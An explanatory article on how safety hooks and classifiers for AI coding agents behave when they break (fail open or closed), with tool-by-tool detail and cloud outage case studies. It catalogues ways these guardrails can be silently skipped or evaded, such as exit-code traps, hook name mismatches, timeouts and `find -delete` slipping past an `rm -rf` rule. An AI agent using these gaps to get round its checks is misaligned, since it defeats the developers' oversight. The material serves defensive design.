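# Fail-open design for safety checks: what a guardrail should do when it breaks

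## What is a safety interceptor, and how can it break?

A safety interceptor, or guardrail, is a program or model that examines an action before an AI agent carries it out and can stop it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and use online services. Each request to use a tool is called a tool call. Developers add interceptors because some tool calls destroy things, but an interceptor is also software and can break. When it breaks and gives no answer, a fail-open design lets the action go ahead, while a fail-closed design stops it. People who build door locks and railway signals have long faced the same choice, and they have not all chosen the same way.

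### One delete command

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete old build files, which a compiler can regenerate. The agent should run `rm -rf ./build` but instead runs `rm -rf ./src`. The `rm` command deletes files, `-r` includes everything inside a folder, and `-f` skips any request for confirmation. The `src` folder holds the source code, so the developer loses any work not saved elsewhere. skills.sh's *DCG* gives this mistake as a reason to install Destructive Command Guard (dcg), a small program that blocks such commands before they run.

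dcg plugs into Claude Code, a coding agent made by the company Anthropic, as a hook: a user-supplied program that the agent's software runs at a fixed point, such as before each tool call. Anthropic describes the exchange in its guide to hooks. Claude Code starts the hook and passes it the proposed call as JSON, a structured text format, with the command inside. The hook reads the command and finishes with an exit code, the number that any program hands back to whatever started it. Exit code 0 means no objection, and the call moves on to the agent's ordinary permission rules. Exit code 2 means block.

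The check's verdict is either allow or block. When the hook blocks an action, it can also return a correction message that describes what was wrong and what the agent should do instead. Claude Code passes this message to the model so that it can try another way.

### Where checks sit, and the two kinds

A check can run before a tool call, as dcg does, or on the model's input or output. Claude Code supports all three, with hooks that run when the user submits a prompt, before a tool call, and when the model finishes a response. A check's position limits what it can do. Anthropic notes that a hook that runs after a tool call can't undo it, and that a hook attached only to the file-editing tools won't run when the agent changes a file through a shell command.

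The simpler kind of check applies fixed rules. One of Anthropic's sample hooks blocks any command that contains the text `rm -rf`. dcg's rules are slightly more precise. According to docs.rs' *destructive_command_guard 0.5.6*, dcg blocks `rm -rf /`, which would try to erase the whole disk, but allows `grep "rm -rf"`, which only searches for that text in a file.

The other kind is a classifier model, which reads the proposed action and judges it. In Claude Code, a hook can send the action to a second model, by default Anthropic's small model Haiku, and get back a yes or no in JSON. A more elaborate, experimental version lets the second model read files and use tools for up to 50 turns before it decides. A model can take account of context that no rule anticipated, such as that `./build` is disposable in this project but `./src` is not. It also needs more time. dcg's makers advertise a delay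 of less than a millisecond, while Claude Code gives a single-question model hook 30 seconds before it times out and the elaborate version 60. A check that depends on a remote model, a network connection and a correctly formatted reply also has more ways to fail to return a verdict.

### Three faults

The check can go wrong on the delete command in three ways, and people often run them together.

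The first is a miss, in which a working check allows a harmful action. For example, the sample rule blocks anything containing `rm -rf`, but it allows `find ./src -delete`, which deletes the same folder without using those characters.

Conversely, a false block occurs when a working check stops a harmless action. Anthropic's guide probably contains one, in a demonstration where Claude tries to run `rm -rf /tmp/build` and the sample hook blocks it. Anthropic is only showing how a block works, but if that temporary folder holds only build output, the developer would have wanted it deleted.

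"No verdict" means the check gave no usable answer. For example, if the agent proposes `rm -rf ./src` and the hook crashes on its first line, Claude Code has neither an allow nor a block to act on.

Misses and false blocks trade off against each other. A broader rule catches more of the harmful commands and stops more of the harmless ones, and a narrower rule does the opposite. No verdict sits outside that trade. A hook that crashes on startup crashes for `ls`, which merely lists files, just as it does for `rm -rf ./src`, and rewriting the rules won't help if the cause is a program missing from the machine. (There is an exception for commands so convoluted that the check can't parse them. There the action itself brings about the breakage.)

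From the outside, a broken check can look like a working check that gave the wrong verdict. When it fails open on a harmful command, the command runs as if the check had missed it. When it fails closed on a harmless one, the developer sees what looks like a false block. But the choice between failing open and failing closed only matters when the check gives no verdict. A team that switches to fail closed because a working rule allowed a bad command, or to fail open because a working rule is too strict, has not fixed the problem.

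### How a check ends up with no verdict

The causes are mostly mundane. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice for hooks covers scripts that Claude Code can't find because the path is wrong, scripts that lack permission to execute, and scripts that rely on `jq`, a tool for reading JSON, on computers where it isn't installed. A hook can therefore work for the person who wrote it but fail on a colleague's computer.

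Another failure in the same list affects the hook's output. Many people have a startup file that prints a greeting whenever a command shell opens. Under some configurations, the greeting appears before the hook's JSON, and Claude Code can't parse the result, even though the check ran and its result may have been correct.

Checks can break in several other ways, none of which requires an attacker. They can time out, have bugs or crash. A check that runs on a server can be unreachable, and even a server that replies may not have given a verdict. Claude Code, for example, accepts a block from a web service only in the body of a successful response, so an error code alone doesn't count as a block. A parser may also fail on complicated input, such as a shell command that contains a whole second program inside quotation marks.

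Some of these breakdowns are easy to notice. For instance, Claude Code prints an error notice when a hook crashes. A silent failure is worse because the check has stopped working while everything looks normal. Claude Code matches hooks to tools by exact, case-sensitive name, so a hook registered for `bash` never starts if the tool is called `Bash`. Nothing crashes and no error appears. The developer sees the agent running commands without objection, as they would if the guardrail were working and had nothing to block.

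### Open, closed and safe

When there is no verdict, a safety check that fails open lets the action proceed, and one that fails closed stops it. "Open" and "closed" are used here as they are for a gate, which lets traffic through when open. The terms can be confusing to people who think of electrical circuits, because an open circuit stops the current.

"Fail-safe" means that a failure leaves things in a safe state, without specifying whether that state is open or closed. Which one is safe depends on what the device is for. A fire exit should unlock when the power fails so that people can get out, but a vault should stay locked. Manufacturers sell electric locks in both versions. On old railway lines, the signal arm drops to "stop" if its cable snaps, because the closed position is the safe one for a train. A single door can even need to be closed to some people and open to others. Smith's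 *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) illustrates fail-safe design with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out and lets insiders leave in an emergency.

Writers on computing have sometimes used "fail safe" to mean failing open, though its best-known use in computer security means nearly the opposite. Slade (2006), in *Dictionary of Information Security*, records that security people sometimes take the term to mean a tendency to fail open, so that access continues when access controls break, sometimes for people who should never have had it. Similarly, skills.sh's *Destructive Command Guard* describes dcg as allowing unrecognized commands by default and calls this "fail-safe".

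### Saltzer and Schroeder's two principles

That use comes from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial that gave the field eight design principles. Two of them are relevant to broken checks. The principle of "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system should deny access by default and list the conditions for granting it, rather than allow access by default and list the people to keep out. They argue that the designers of a large system will fail to think about some objects properly, and that mistakenly refusing access to those objects is safer than mistakenly allowing it.

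For the coding agent, the principle would mean a list of permitted commands. If the list contains `ls` and `git status` and the agent proposes `rm -rf ./src`, the check blocks the command because it isn't listed. The check is working here, since it read the command and compared it with the list. Designers can decide separately what happens when the check crashes before it reads anything. They can make a guardrail fail open or closed, whether it normally blocks or allows commands it doesn't recognize. dcg is permissive in both cases. It allows commands it doesn't recognize, and its makers promise that timeouts and parse errors will never block work.

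A designer who cites the 1975 principle as authority for failing closed is extending it. The extension is reasonable, and Saltzer and Schroeder supply part of the argument for it. They note that a mistake in a mechanism that explicitly grants access tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in one that explicitly denies access tends to let people in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They are discussing errors of design and implementation, but the point carries over well to crashes. Developers will complain within minutes about a check that fails closed, but one that fails open can stay broken for a long time.

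The assumption that a refusal does no harm carries over less well. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci argues that "denied access" is a safe state only if the purpose of the system is to use information. If a computer refuses Alice a file, she still has everything she had before she asked. When software controls physical things, refusing someone control can be dangerous. One of Massacci's examples is a heating system in the Finnish town of Lappeenranta. An attack flooded its internet connection, and the heaters kept rebooting to try to reconnect until the heating shut down in freezing weather.

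A coding agent falls somewhere between the two. Refusing `rm -rf ./src` leaves the files as they were, but refusing the second half of a database change might leave the database in a worse state than finishing the change or never starting it. Massacci also found little guidance on how to choose. A United States government catalogue of security measures calls for organizations to select an appropriate failure mode, open or closed, without explaining how.

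The principle began as a rule about access control. In *SoK*, Ruohonen (2024) reviews 148 papers on safe and secure defaults and describes how later writers made the rule general by replacing the word "access" with whatever they had in mind. Only two of the papers explicitly cite the 1975 tutorial. The table of fields lists a single paper under artificial intelligence, and Ruohonen suspects that it contains "tortured phrases", the odd synonyms that paraphrasing software leaves behind. At least in that sample, nobody had worked out what the principle should mean for an agent's guardrail.

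Another reason to apply it carefully is that Saltzer and Schroeder deliberately left out mechanisms that guard against accidents and that a user can bypass on purpose. They called such mechanisms "often essential" but of little value against a systematic attack. A program that catches an agent's typing errors is largely this kind of mechanism.

The other relevant principle is "psychological acceptability". The interface should be easy enough to use that people "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly", and it should match the user's own idea of what the protection is for. This can conflict with fail-safe defaults, at least once a designer has extended those to cover crashes. If `jq` is missing and the hook fails closed, it blocks `rm -rf ./src`, but also `ls`, the test suite and the command that would install `jq`. An exception, which is a deliberate and recorded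 permission for an action that the check would block, doesn't fit this case because no rule has fired. A developer in a hurry may well use the Claude Code setting that disables all of the user's hooks at once, which removes the check even for commands it used to handle correctly.

Psychological acceptability does not necessarily favor failing open. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for matching the user's mental picture because a mismatch leads to mistakes, and a check that fails open without a visible warning creates that mismatch. The developer still believes the check is protecting the source folder from the agent, and may give the agent more freedom as a result.

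## What do AI agent tools do today when a check breaks?

In late 2026, most agent tools let an action through when a hook or command guard breaks, but block it when the check that breaks is a model reviewing actions in place of a person. Few products apply one rule throughout. In Claude Code, for example, the result can depend on the exit code, the type of hook and whether a Windows user has installed Git.

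### Claude Code's hooks, step by step

Suppose a team writes a script that looks for dangerous deletions and registers it as a hook, and the agent then proposes `rm -rf ./src`. Anthropic describes what can happen next in its hooks reference.

If a script exits with code 0, Claude Code applies its permission rules to the call. The script can also print a verdict as JSON when it exits with 0, for example to deny the call. Exit code 2 blocks the call even if the script printed JSON that allows it.

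Any other exit code normally counts as a "non-blocking error". The developer sees a notice in the transcript, and the call moves on to the permission rules as if the script had exited with 0. Claude Code does the same when the script never starts, for example because someone mistyped its path, or when it exits with 0 but prints broken JSON.

A hook that times out also fails open, but only after a delay. On most events, a hook that runs a command has ten minutes to finish by default. If the script is still hanging after that, Claude Code cancels it, discards its output and sends the call on to the permission rules. Anthropic warns people not to "count on a stalled hook to act as a gate".

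### Why exit code 1 doesn't block

By Unix convention, a program exits with 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails. A developer who follows this convention may write a hook script that recognizes `rm -rf ./src`, prints an error message and exits with 1. Claude Code treats that result as an error in the hook and lets the call continue. Testing the script by hand won't reveal the problem, because in a terminal it appears to reject the command. Anthropic tells developers to use exit code 2 when a hook enforces a policy.

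There is a reasonable case for not treating 1 as a verdict. Python and Node.js programs also exit with 1 when an unhandled error crashes them, so the code can't separate an objection from a bug. Reserving 2 for blocking removes most of that ambiguity, at the cost of surprising people who know the convention. (A script that exits with 1 can still block if it also prints a valid JSON denial, since Claude Code reads the JSON anyway.)

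Even when a check returns 2, the script that runs it can return 0. A shell script normally returns the exit code of its last command, so if it runs the check and then uploads usage statistics, a successful upload replaces the check's 2 with a 0. Anthropic's sample script avoids this by exiting immediately when the check returns anything other than 0. A denial can also be lost if the script leaves the decision to a background process and exits, because Claude Code soon stops reading the script's output.

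A broken hook can also block actions by accident. Python exits with code 2 when it can't find the script file, so a hook that points to a missing Python script can block every shell command. On a few events, such as when Claude finishes a response, Claude Code treats this as a non-blocking error if the hook exits with code 2, prints no ordinary output and reports a missing file.

### Making a hook fail closed

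Since version 2.1.295 of Claude Code, developers can add the setting `onFailure: "block"` to a hook that runs a command or calls a web service. Claude Code then blocks the action if the hook fails to start, times out or returns invalid output. It also blocks the action if a command exits with a code other than 0 or 2, or if the web service is unreachable or returns an error status.

Anthropic suggests testing the setting by asking Claude to run `ls` while the script is missing. Claude Code blocks the command and names the setting in the error message. Without the setting, `ls` runs.

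The setting also removes the exit code 1 trap, but hooks that exit with 1 only to warn the developer will now block the call, even if they print JSON that explicitly allows it. To warn without blocking, a hook has to exit with 0 and put the warning in its JSON.

`onFailure` has no effect on four events that occur when an agent is about to stop or finish something: Stop, SubagentStop, TaskCompleted and TeammateIdle. On these events, a block tells the agent to keep working. For example, a team might use a Stop hook to run the test suite and exit with 2 if a test fails, so that Claude goes back and fixes the code. If the hook's script were missing and that failure counted as a block, Claude Code would send Claude back to work every time it tried to finish, with no failing test to fix. Failing open at least lets the agent stop. Anthropic's explanation is that "Claude can't repair a hook that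 won't run".

The setting also doesn't affect hooks that run in the background, and Anthropic doesn't offer it for hooks that call a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside services. If the MCP server isn't connected or the tool returns an error, the action continues. A team that wants its security scanner to fail closed would do better to call it from a command or web service hook.

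Several failures block without any setting:

- **Callbacks that time out.** The Agent SDK is Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into other software, and it lets developers write a hook as a function in their own program. If that function times out before a tool call, Claude Code blocks the call. It does the same for a user's prompt, and Anthropic's reason there is that the callback may be a policy gate that "must not fail open".
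- **Model switches.** If a hook that runs before a change of model times out, the change doesn't happen.
- **New working copies.** When a hook runs on the creation of a worktree, a second working copy of a repository, any exit code other than 0 makes the creation fail. Here, exit code 1 does block.
- **Some Windows computers.** Without Git Bash, a command shell that comes with Git for Windows, Claude Code runs many hooks in Microsoft's PowerShell instead. A failed hook can then block the tool call even if nobody has set `onFailure`.

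The Windows case is the most awkward because the hook's behavior can change without anyone editing the hook. Once the developer installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash, the same hook goes back to failing open. Anthropic advises people who depend on the blocking behavior to set `onFailure` explicitly.

Failures are hardest to notice in hooks that change what appears on screen. Anthropic suggests using these hooks to hide API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services, among other things. If such a hook crashes or exceeds its ten-second limit, Claude Code displays the original text. It records a crash, such as one caused by a missing `jq`, only in its debugging output, so a developer sharing a screen would get no warning before the key appeared.

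### The same hook in another agent

A hook that blocks correctly in Claude Code may not block in other agents. Emanuel and Gordon's *dcg (Destructive Command Guard)* describes how dcg, the program from the previous section, adapts to each of the coding agents it supports. OpenAI's Codex accepts exit code 2 with a reason in the error output, but it rejects JSON that contains fields it doesn't recognize, so a denial in Claude Code's format would show up in Codex as a failed hook. dcg detects which agent started it and changes its reply to match.

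In Nous Research's Hermes Agent, a hook can block an action only by returning a block decision as JSON, so a script that relies on exit code 2 never blocks anything. When Hermes runs without a terminal, as in a scheduled job, it also silently drops hooks that the user hasn't approved. This account comes from dcg's developers, not the makers of Codex and Hermes, but dcg would not work in those agents if the account were badly wrong.

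### Two command guards with opposite labels

dcg describes itself as fail-open. Its main difficulty is code embedded in a shell command, such as Python in quotation marks after `python -c`. dcg first searches the command for signs of embedded code. If it finds any, it extracts the code and then parses it according to the grammar of the language, looking for destructive operations. Extraction has a limit of 50 milliseconds by default, and there are further limits of 1 megabyte and 10,000 lines.

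Any of these steps can fail, and Emanuel and Gordon list what dcg does in each case as of version 0.5.6:

| What goes wrong in dcg | What dcg does |
|---|---|
| It can't parse the embedded code | Allows the command and warns |
| Extraction takes too long | Allows the command and warns |
| The embedded code is too large | Allows the command after a simpler check |
| A text pattern takes too long to match | Allows the command and warns |
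| The search of the parsed code fails | Skips that piece of code and checks the rest |
| The whole analysis exceeds 200 milliseconds | Allows the command immediately and logs a warning |

Their stated reason is that blocking a legitimate command disrupts work more than missing a dangerous one.

The simpler check limits how much this lets through. It is a quick text search for a short list of destructive operations, including `rm -rf`, `git reset --hard` and `shutil.rmtree`, which deletes a folder and its contents in Python. If the agent writes malformed Python that contains `shutil.rmtree("src")`, dcg can't parse the code but can still find the function's name. The list above mentions this check only for oversized code, but elsewhere Emanuel and Gordon say it also covers parse errors and extraction timeouts. It probably doesn't run once the 200 milliseconds are up, since dcg then allows the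 command immediately.

Users who want dcg to fail closed can set `fallback_on_parse_error` and `fallback_on_timeout` to false. dcg then blocks commands whose embedded code it can't analyze, and explains why. A separate setting changes the 200-millisecond limit.

A team that wants to fail closed throughout needs both these settings and Claude Code's `onFailure`. When dcg abandons its check of a command and allows it, dcg exits normally, so Claude Code treats the hook as having worked and `onFailure` doesn't apply. If the dcg program is missing or crashes on startup, its strict mode never takes effect, and only Claude Code's setting determines whether the command runs.

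cc-safety-net, a similar guard by a developer who publishes as kenryu, has advertised the opposite approach. An undated description of the package, *pi safety net*, lists "Fail-closed by default" among its features and explains that malformed hook input, invalid configuration and broken rule files cause a block. Commands that the guard can't parse are on the same list, but with a qualification: it blocks them only in strict mode.

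The presets described in *cc-safety-net* (kenryu, 2026) for version 2.3.3 in September fit that qualification. Standard, which kenryu recommends for normal coding, blocks commands that the guard recognizes as destructive. Strict also blocks commands that it can't parse or whose effect it can't work out in advance, so it occasionally blocks harmless advanced shell commands. Paranoid also blocks `rm -rf` inside the project. Under Standard, `rm -rf ./src` would therefore probably get past cc-safety-net even when the guard is working correctly.

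By default, the "fail-open" guard and the "fail-closed" guard apparently both let through a command that neither can parse, so the labels reflect how each developer thinks of the tool more than what happens to the command. dcg at least documents a fallback search for that case, and both guards block the command in their strict modes.

The label "fail-closed" also didn't last, and it appears in neither the September README nor the November one for version 2.7.10. According to the September README, a broken configuration file "never blocks anything", which contradicts the undated description. In November, kenryu explains that when the configuration is broken, the guard falls back to safe defaults rather than stopping the agent. This differs from failing open because the built-in rules still work and the user loses only the customized ones, and from failing closed because harmless commands still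 run.

Version 2.3.3 no longer loads rules that users wrote in an older configuration format. kenryu warns that these rules "enforce nothing" and that normal use won't reveal the problem, because the commands still run. Programmers who call the guard from their own software get stricter advice, which is not to run a command if the check throws an error.

### DefenseClaw's two settings

Cisco's DefenseClaw uses small hook scripts and a gateway, a separate program that inspects each action and returns a verdict. The check breaks when the gateway doesn't respond or when it responds with something the script can't use. Each case has its own setting, and both fail open by default, according to Cisco's *Fail modes* as it stood in May 2026.

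`DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY` controls what the script does when it can't reach the gateway or the gateway returns a server error (status code 500 or higher). By default, the script allows the action and prints a warning. If the user sets the variable to 1, the script blocks the action instead. Cisco chose the default because it considers disabling a developer's tools while the gateway restarts worse than a short gap in monitoring.

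`hook_fail_mode` controls what the script does when the gateway returns malformed JSON, no verdict, or an error code in the 400s, which normally means the request was at fault. By default (`open`), the script allows the action, prints a warning and logs the failure. If the user changes the setting to `closed`, the script blocks the action. Cisco considers these bad responses a likely sign of misconfiguration and points out that blocking makes them impossible to ignore, but it still recommends `open` for developers' laptops, automated build machines and ordinary production systems.

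For stricter production systems with a single customer, Cisco recommends blocking when the gateway returns a bad answer but not when it is unreachable. It recommends blocking in both cases only for regulated systems that serve several customers and can't miss an inspection. With that setting, even a brief gateway restart stops the agent, so Cisco tells operators to make sure someone gets an alert as soon as the gateway goes down. Cisco's *defenseclaw-gateway watchdog* describes a small monitoring program that developers can run on their own computers, which sends a desktop notification when the gateway is unreachable or degraded.

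Having separate settings is useful because the two faults need different repairs, but they are easy to get wrong. Setting `hook_fail_mode` to `closed` doesn't provide protection during an outage, though an operator might reasonably expect it to. A third setting overrides `hook_fail_mode` for one terminal session. An older setting, `claude_code.fail_mode`, defaults to `closed` and still appears in DefenseClaw's configuration editor, but the hook scripts don't read it. An operator could therefore see `closed` in the editor while running a guardrail that fails open.

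Not all hosted scanners share Cisco's default. One plugin sends an agent's messages to Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from Palo Alto Networks. According to the plugin's *Fail Modes Guide*, it fails closed on API errors, timeouts and network failures unless the user changes the single setting that covers all three. When it fails closed on an outgoing message, it replaces the content with an error.

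### When the check is a model

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, the classifier, to review actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. According to Anthropic, auto mode has been the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283, so many users now depend on a check that can go down. When the classifier returns no verdict, auto mode generally fails closed.

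In many sessions, Anthropic's server reviews the proposed actions while it produces the main model's response. In these sessions, Claude Code denies any action for which the server returns no verdict. The verdict can be missing because the check timed out, the connection dropped before the results arrived, or a company's proxy rewrote the results into something Claude Code can't read. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can stop the agent's turn. A hook can cause the same denial by changing a command after the server has reviewed it.

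If the server doesn't review the session, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier, by default Claude Sonnet 5. If that model is unavailable from the user's provider, Claude Code tries another, usually the one already running the session. The user is left without a verdict only when these substitutes fail. Claude Code blocks the action if the classifier's reply doesn't parse, or if a separate safety system refuses the classifier's request. Anthropic's published error list includes the message "Auto mode could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety".

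Some of these failures last. For example, Anthropic notes that an account on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models, may lack permission to use the classifier model. Auto mode then can't determine whether an action is safe, and the error can keep returning until someone fixes the account.

When the tool fails closed during a classifier outage, most file reads and most edits in the project folder still work because they skip the classifier. Many shell commands and network requests fail.

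Claude Code users can find it harder to override a block caused by a missing verdict than an ordinary block. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the user and lists the action in a menu where the user can approve another attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user about each action. According to Anthropic, when the classifier's reply doesn't parse or a safety system refuses the classifier's request, Claude Code blocks the action without the notification or the menu entry. Refused requests also don't count toward the limits of three and twenty. The user can still switch to Manual mode and approve actions personally, but has to think of doing so.

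Auto mode fails open in one place. When a subagent (a helper that handles part of the main agent's task) finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report anyway, with a note that the main agent should verify the work before acting on it. Other reviews limit the risk, since the classifier has already had the chance to review the subagent's assignment and individual actions, and it will also review what the main agent does next.

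OpenAI's Codex has a comparable feature, Auto-review, in which a model can make approval decisions in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. This implies that the action didn't run, since the agent would hardly need to be told this otherwise, but OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt. Aident's *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found*, a software vendor's troubleshooting post, refers to an action that "fails closed" when the provider doesn't offer the reviewer model, which is weak evidence that Codex doesn't run an action when its review fails.

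Telling the agent about the timeout is sensible whether Codex fails open or closed, because an agent that mistakes an outage for a denial may abandon a correct plan or look for a worse way to do the same thing.

### The defaults side by side

| Check | Cause of no verdict | Default result | Setting that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code command or web service hook, before a tool call | Failed start, crash, timeout or invalid output | Call continues to the permission rules | `onFailure: "block"` |
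| Claude Code MCP hook | Server not connected, or tool error | Call continues | `onFailure` doesn't apply |
| Agent SDK callback, before a tool call | Timeout | Claude Code blocks the call | Not stated |
| dcg | Embedded code that it can't parse or extract in time | Allows, with a warning | `fallback_on_parse_error` and `fallback_on_timeout` |
| dcg | Analysis longer than 200 ms | Allows, with a warning in the log | `DCG_HOOK_TIMEOUT_MS` changes the limit |
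| cc-safety-net | Command that it can't parse | Apparently allows | Strict or Paranoid preset |
| DefenseClaw | Unreachable gateway or server error | Allows, with a warning | `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY=1` |
| DefenseClaw | Unusable answer from the gateway | Allows, with a warning and a log entry | `hook_fail_mode: closed` |
| Prisma AIRS plugin | API error, timeout or network failure | Blocks | `fail_closed: false` |
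| Claude Code auto mode | No verdict from the server or classifier | Denies | None stated; the user can leave auto mode |
| Codex Auto-review | Timeout | Apparently doesn't run the action | Not stated |

The protections that remain when a check breaks probably explain much of this pattern. A Claude Code hook runs before the permission rules, so a call that gets past a broken hook may still face another check. Auto mode's classifier replaces the user's approval, and often no other check follows it. The Prisma AIRS plugin fits this explanation less well, since it fails closed even though an agent may have other protections.

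The effect of a broken hook therefore depends on which mode Claude Code is in. Suppose dcg crashes on startup, `onFailure` isn't set, and the agent proposes `rm -rf ./src`. In Manual mode, Claude Code normally asks the user before running the command. In auto mode, the command goes to the classifier, whose default rules block irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. In the mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude Code approves many `rm` commands inside the project folder without asking, so the deletion may well go ahead. In the mode that bypasses permissions, Claude Code skips nearly all prompts and safety checks, so dcg was probably the only thing protecting the folder.

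## Can a safety check cause the failure it was meant to prevent?

It can, and it has done so on a large scale. Between July 2024 and December 2025, faults in protective software crashed millions of Windows computers, disrupted Google Cloud around the world and twice made Cloudflare's network return errors for ordinary web traffic. No attacker caused any of these outages. The operators published detailed reports, so we can work out what a different failure setting would have changed. Failing open would have prevented most of the Google outage but could not have helped the Windows computers.

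### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Programs use Google Cloud by sending requests to its APIs. Before serving a request, Google checks that it is authorized and that the customer hasn't exceeded a quota, or limit on use. A program called Service Control does part of this checking. It runs separately in each region and reads quotas and policies from a database there. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains how Service Control failed in every region at once.

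On May 29, Google added code to Service Control for a new quota check. Google released the code one region at a time, which should have exposed a serious bug early. But the faulty part ran only when Service Control read a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet, so the gradual release did not expose the bug.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with fields accidentally left blank entered the database, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed when it tried to use the missing data, and crashed again after each restart because it loaded the same policy. Requests that needed its approval failed, including ordinary ones.

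Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new code had an off switch, which they had applied everywhere by about 40 minutes into the outage. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some Google products took longer to recover. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's status updates, gives a total duration of 7 hours and 27 minutes.

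The outage also affected Google's public status page, which depended on the infrastructure that had failed, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that "if a corresponding check fails, Service Control can still serve API requests." Failing open is an easy choice for a quota check. If the new check had failed open on June 12, some customers might have exceeded their limits until engineers fixed it, but most people would have noticed nothing.

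Failing open would be a bad choice for authorization, because a crash could then give strangers access to customers' data. Splitting up the program matters because if one crash disables several checks together, Google can't let requests skip the quota check while still enforcing the authorization check.

A program that has crashed can't apply its own fail-open rule. Either its code has to catch the error before the crash, or the program that called it has to handle the missing answer.

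### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, passing on ordinary requests and filtering out attacks. One of its filters, Bot Management, uses a machine learning model to score each request by whether it seems to come from a person or an automated program. Website owners can write rules based on the score, for example to block likely bots.

The model depends on a file that lists the traits, or "features", it should consider. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to all its servers, because bot operators change their methods quickly. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. After the change, the query that builds the file began returning duplicate rows. The model normally uses about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200, but the new file contained more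 than 200.

The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, a website was using. The newer version had no code to handle an oversized file, so it crashed, and visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so website owners who had told Cloudflare to block bots blocked many real people. Owners on the older version who didn't use the score in their rules saw no effect.

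The older proxy nearly failed open, since it didn't reject anything itself. But when it had no score, it filled in a number, and the customers' rules treated that number as a real score. Designing a check to fail open includes deciding what the next program will receive when the check breaks, because a default value can do as much damage as an error.

The fault was unusually confusing to diagnose. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so every five minutes Cloudflare's servers received either a good file or a bad one, and the whole network recovered and failed again. The engineers suspected an attack, which seemed more likely because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time.

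By 14:30 the engineers had stopped producing new files, sent out an old one and restarted the proxy, and most traffic was flowing again. The last services recovered at 17:06. By that timeline, the main outage lasted about three hours. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan the company published a month later, puts it at roughly two hours and ten minutes.

The plan identifies two places where better handling would have made it unlikely that any customer was affected. The code that read the file could have fallen back on settings that Cloudflare had already validated, and the model would have lost only its latest tuning. Failing that, the proxy could have let requests through with a "passable classification" when Bot Management broke. The first remedy has almost no downside. The second would have let in some bots for up to three hours, which matters to a shop that uses the filter against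 ticket or sneaker resellers. Most website owners, though, would surely prefer that to an error page.

Other Cloudflare products broke in different ways during the same outage:

- **Email Security** lost a source of information about senders' reputations. It caught less spam, but mail kept arriving, and Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers.
- **Access**, which controls who can log in to a company's internal applications, refused most new logins until 13:05. People who were already logged in could carry on.
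- **Turnstile**, which checks that a visitor is human, didn't load. Cloudflare uses it on its own login page, so many customers couldn't get in to change their settings.

Cloudflare Access should not fail open, because it would then admit anyone to a company's internal systems. For Email Security, missing some spam is acceptable. Turnstile is a harder case, because its failure locked customers out of the controls they might have used to work around the outage. Cloudflare's own security systems also kept some of its engineers from reaching the tools they needed for the repair.

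### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had a second outage, this time in its web application firewall, which checks requests for known attacks. Researchers had just disclosed a critical vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. To protect as many React users as possible, engineers were raising the amount of each request that the firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025).

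An internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. The engineers didn't need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off.

To do this, they used a "killswitch" that Cloudflare had built to disable misbehaving rules quickly. It had worked in past incidents, but Cloudflare had never applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules. The killswitch correctly skipped the test rules, but later code tried to read their missing results and raised an error. The older version of the proxy answered requests with an error code, and visitors saw blank pages. The newer version, which had crashed in November, was unaffected.

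The change reached every server within seconds. The outage hit customers who were on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. Together they accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare served. Engineers reversed the change, and service returned after about 25 minutes.

Failing open would have been riskier here than in November. It would have kept the websites up, but potentially without a firewall while attackers were looking for unpatched React sites. The owner of a news site that doesn't use React would gladly accept that risk for 25 minutes, but a vulnerable shop that stores customers' addresses might be better off offline.

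The choice was probably avoidable. The missing results belonged to test rules that blocked nothing, so the proxy could have ignored them and kept enforcing the real rules.

Cloudflare promised that if a configuration file was corrupt or exceeded a limit, its systems would log the error and either return to a known-good state or pass traffic without scoring it. It also expected to let customers choose whether some services fail open or closed. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that the work was complete. Its systems now use the last working configuration where they can. Otherwise, they fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none, and Bot Management fails open.

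### CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024

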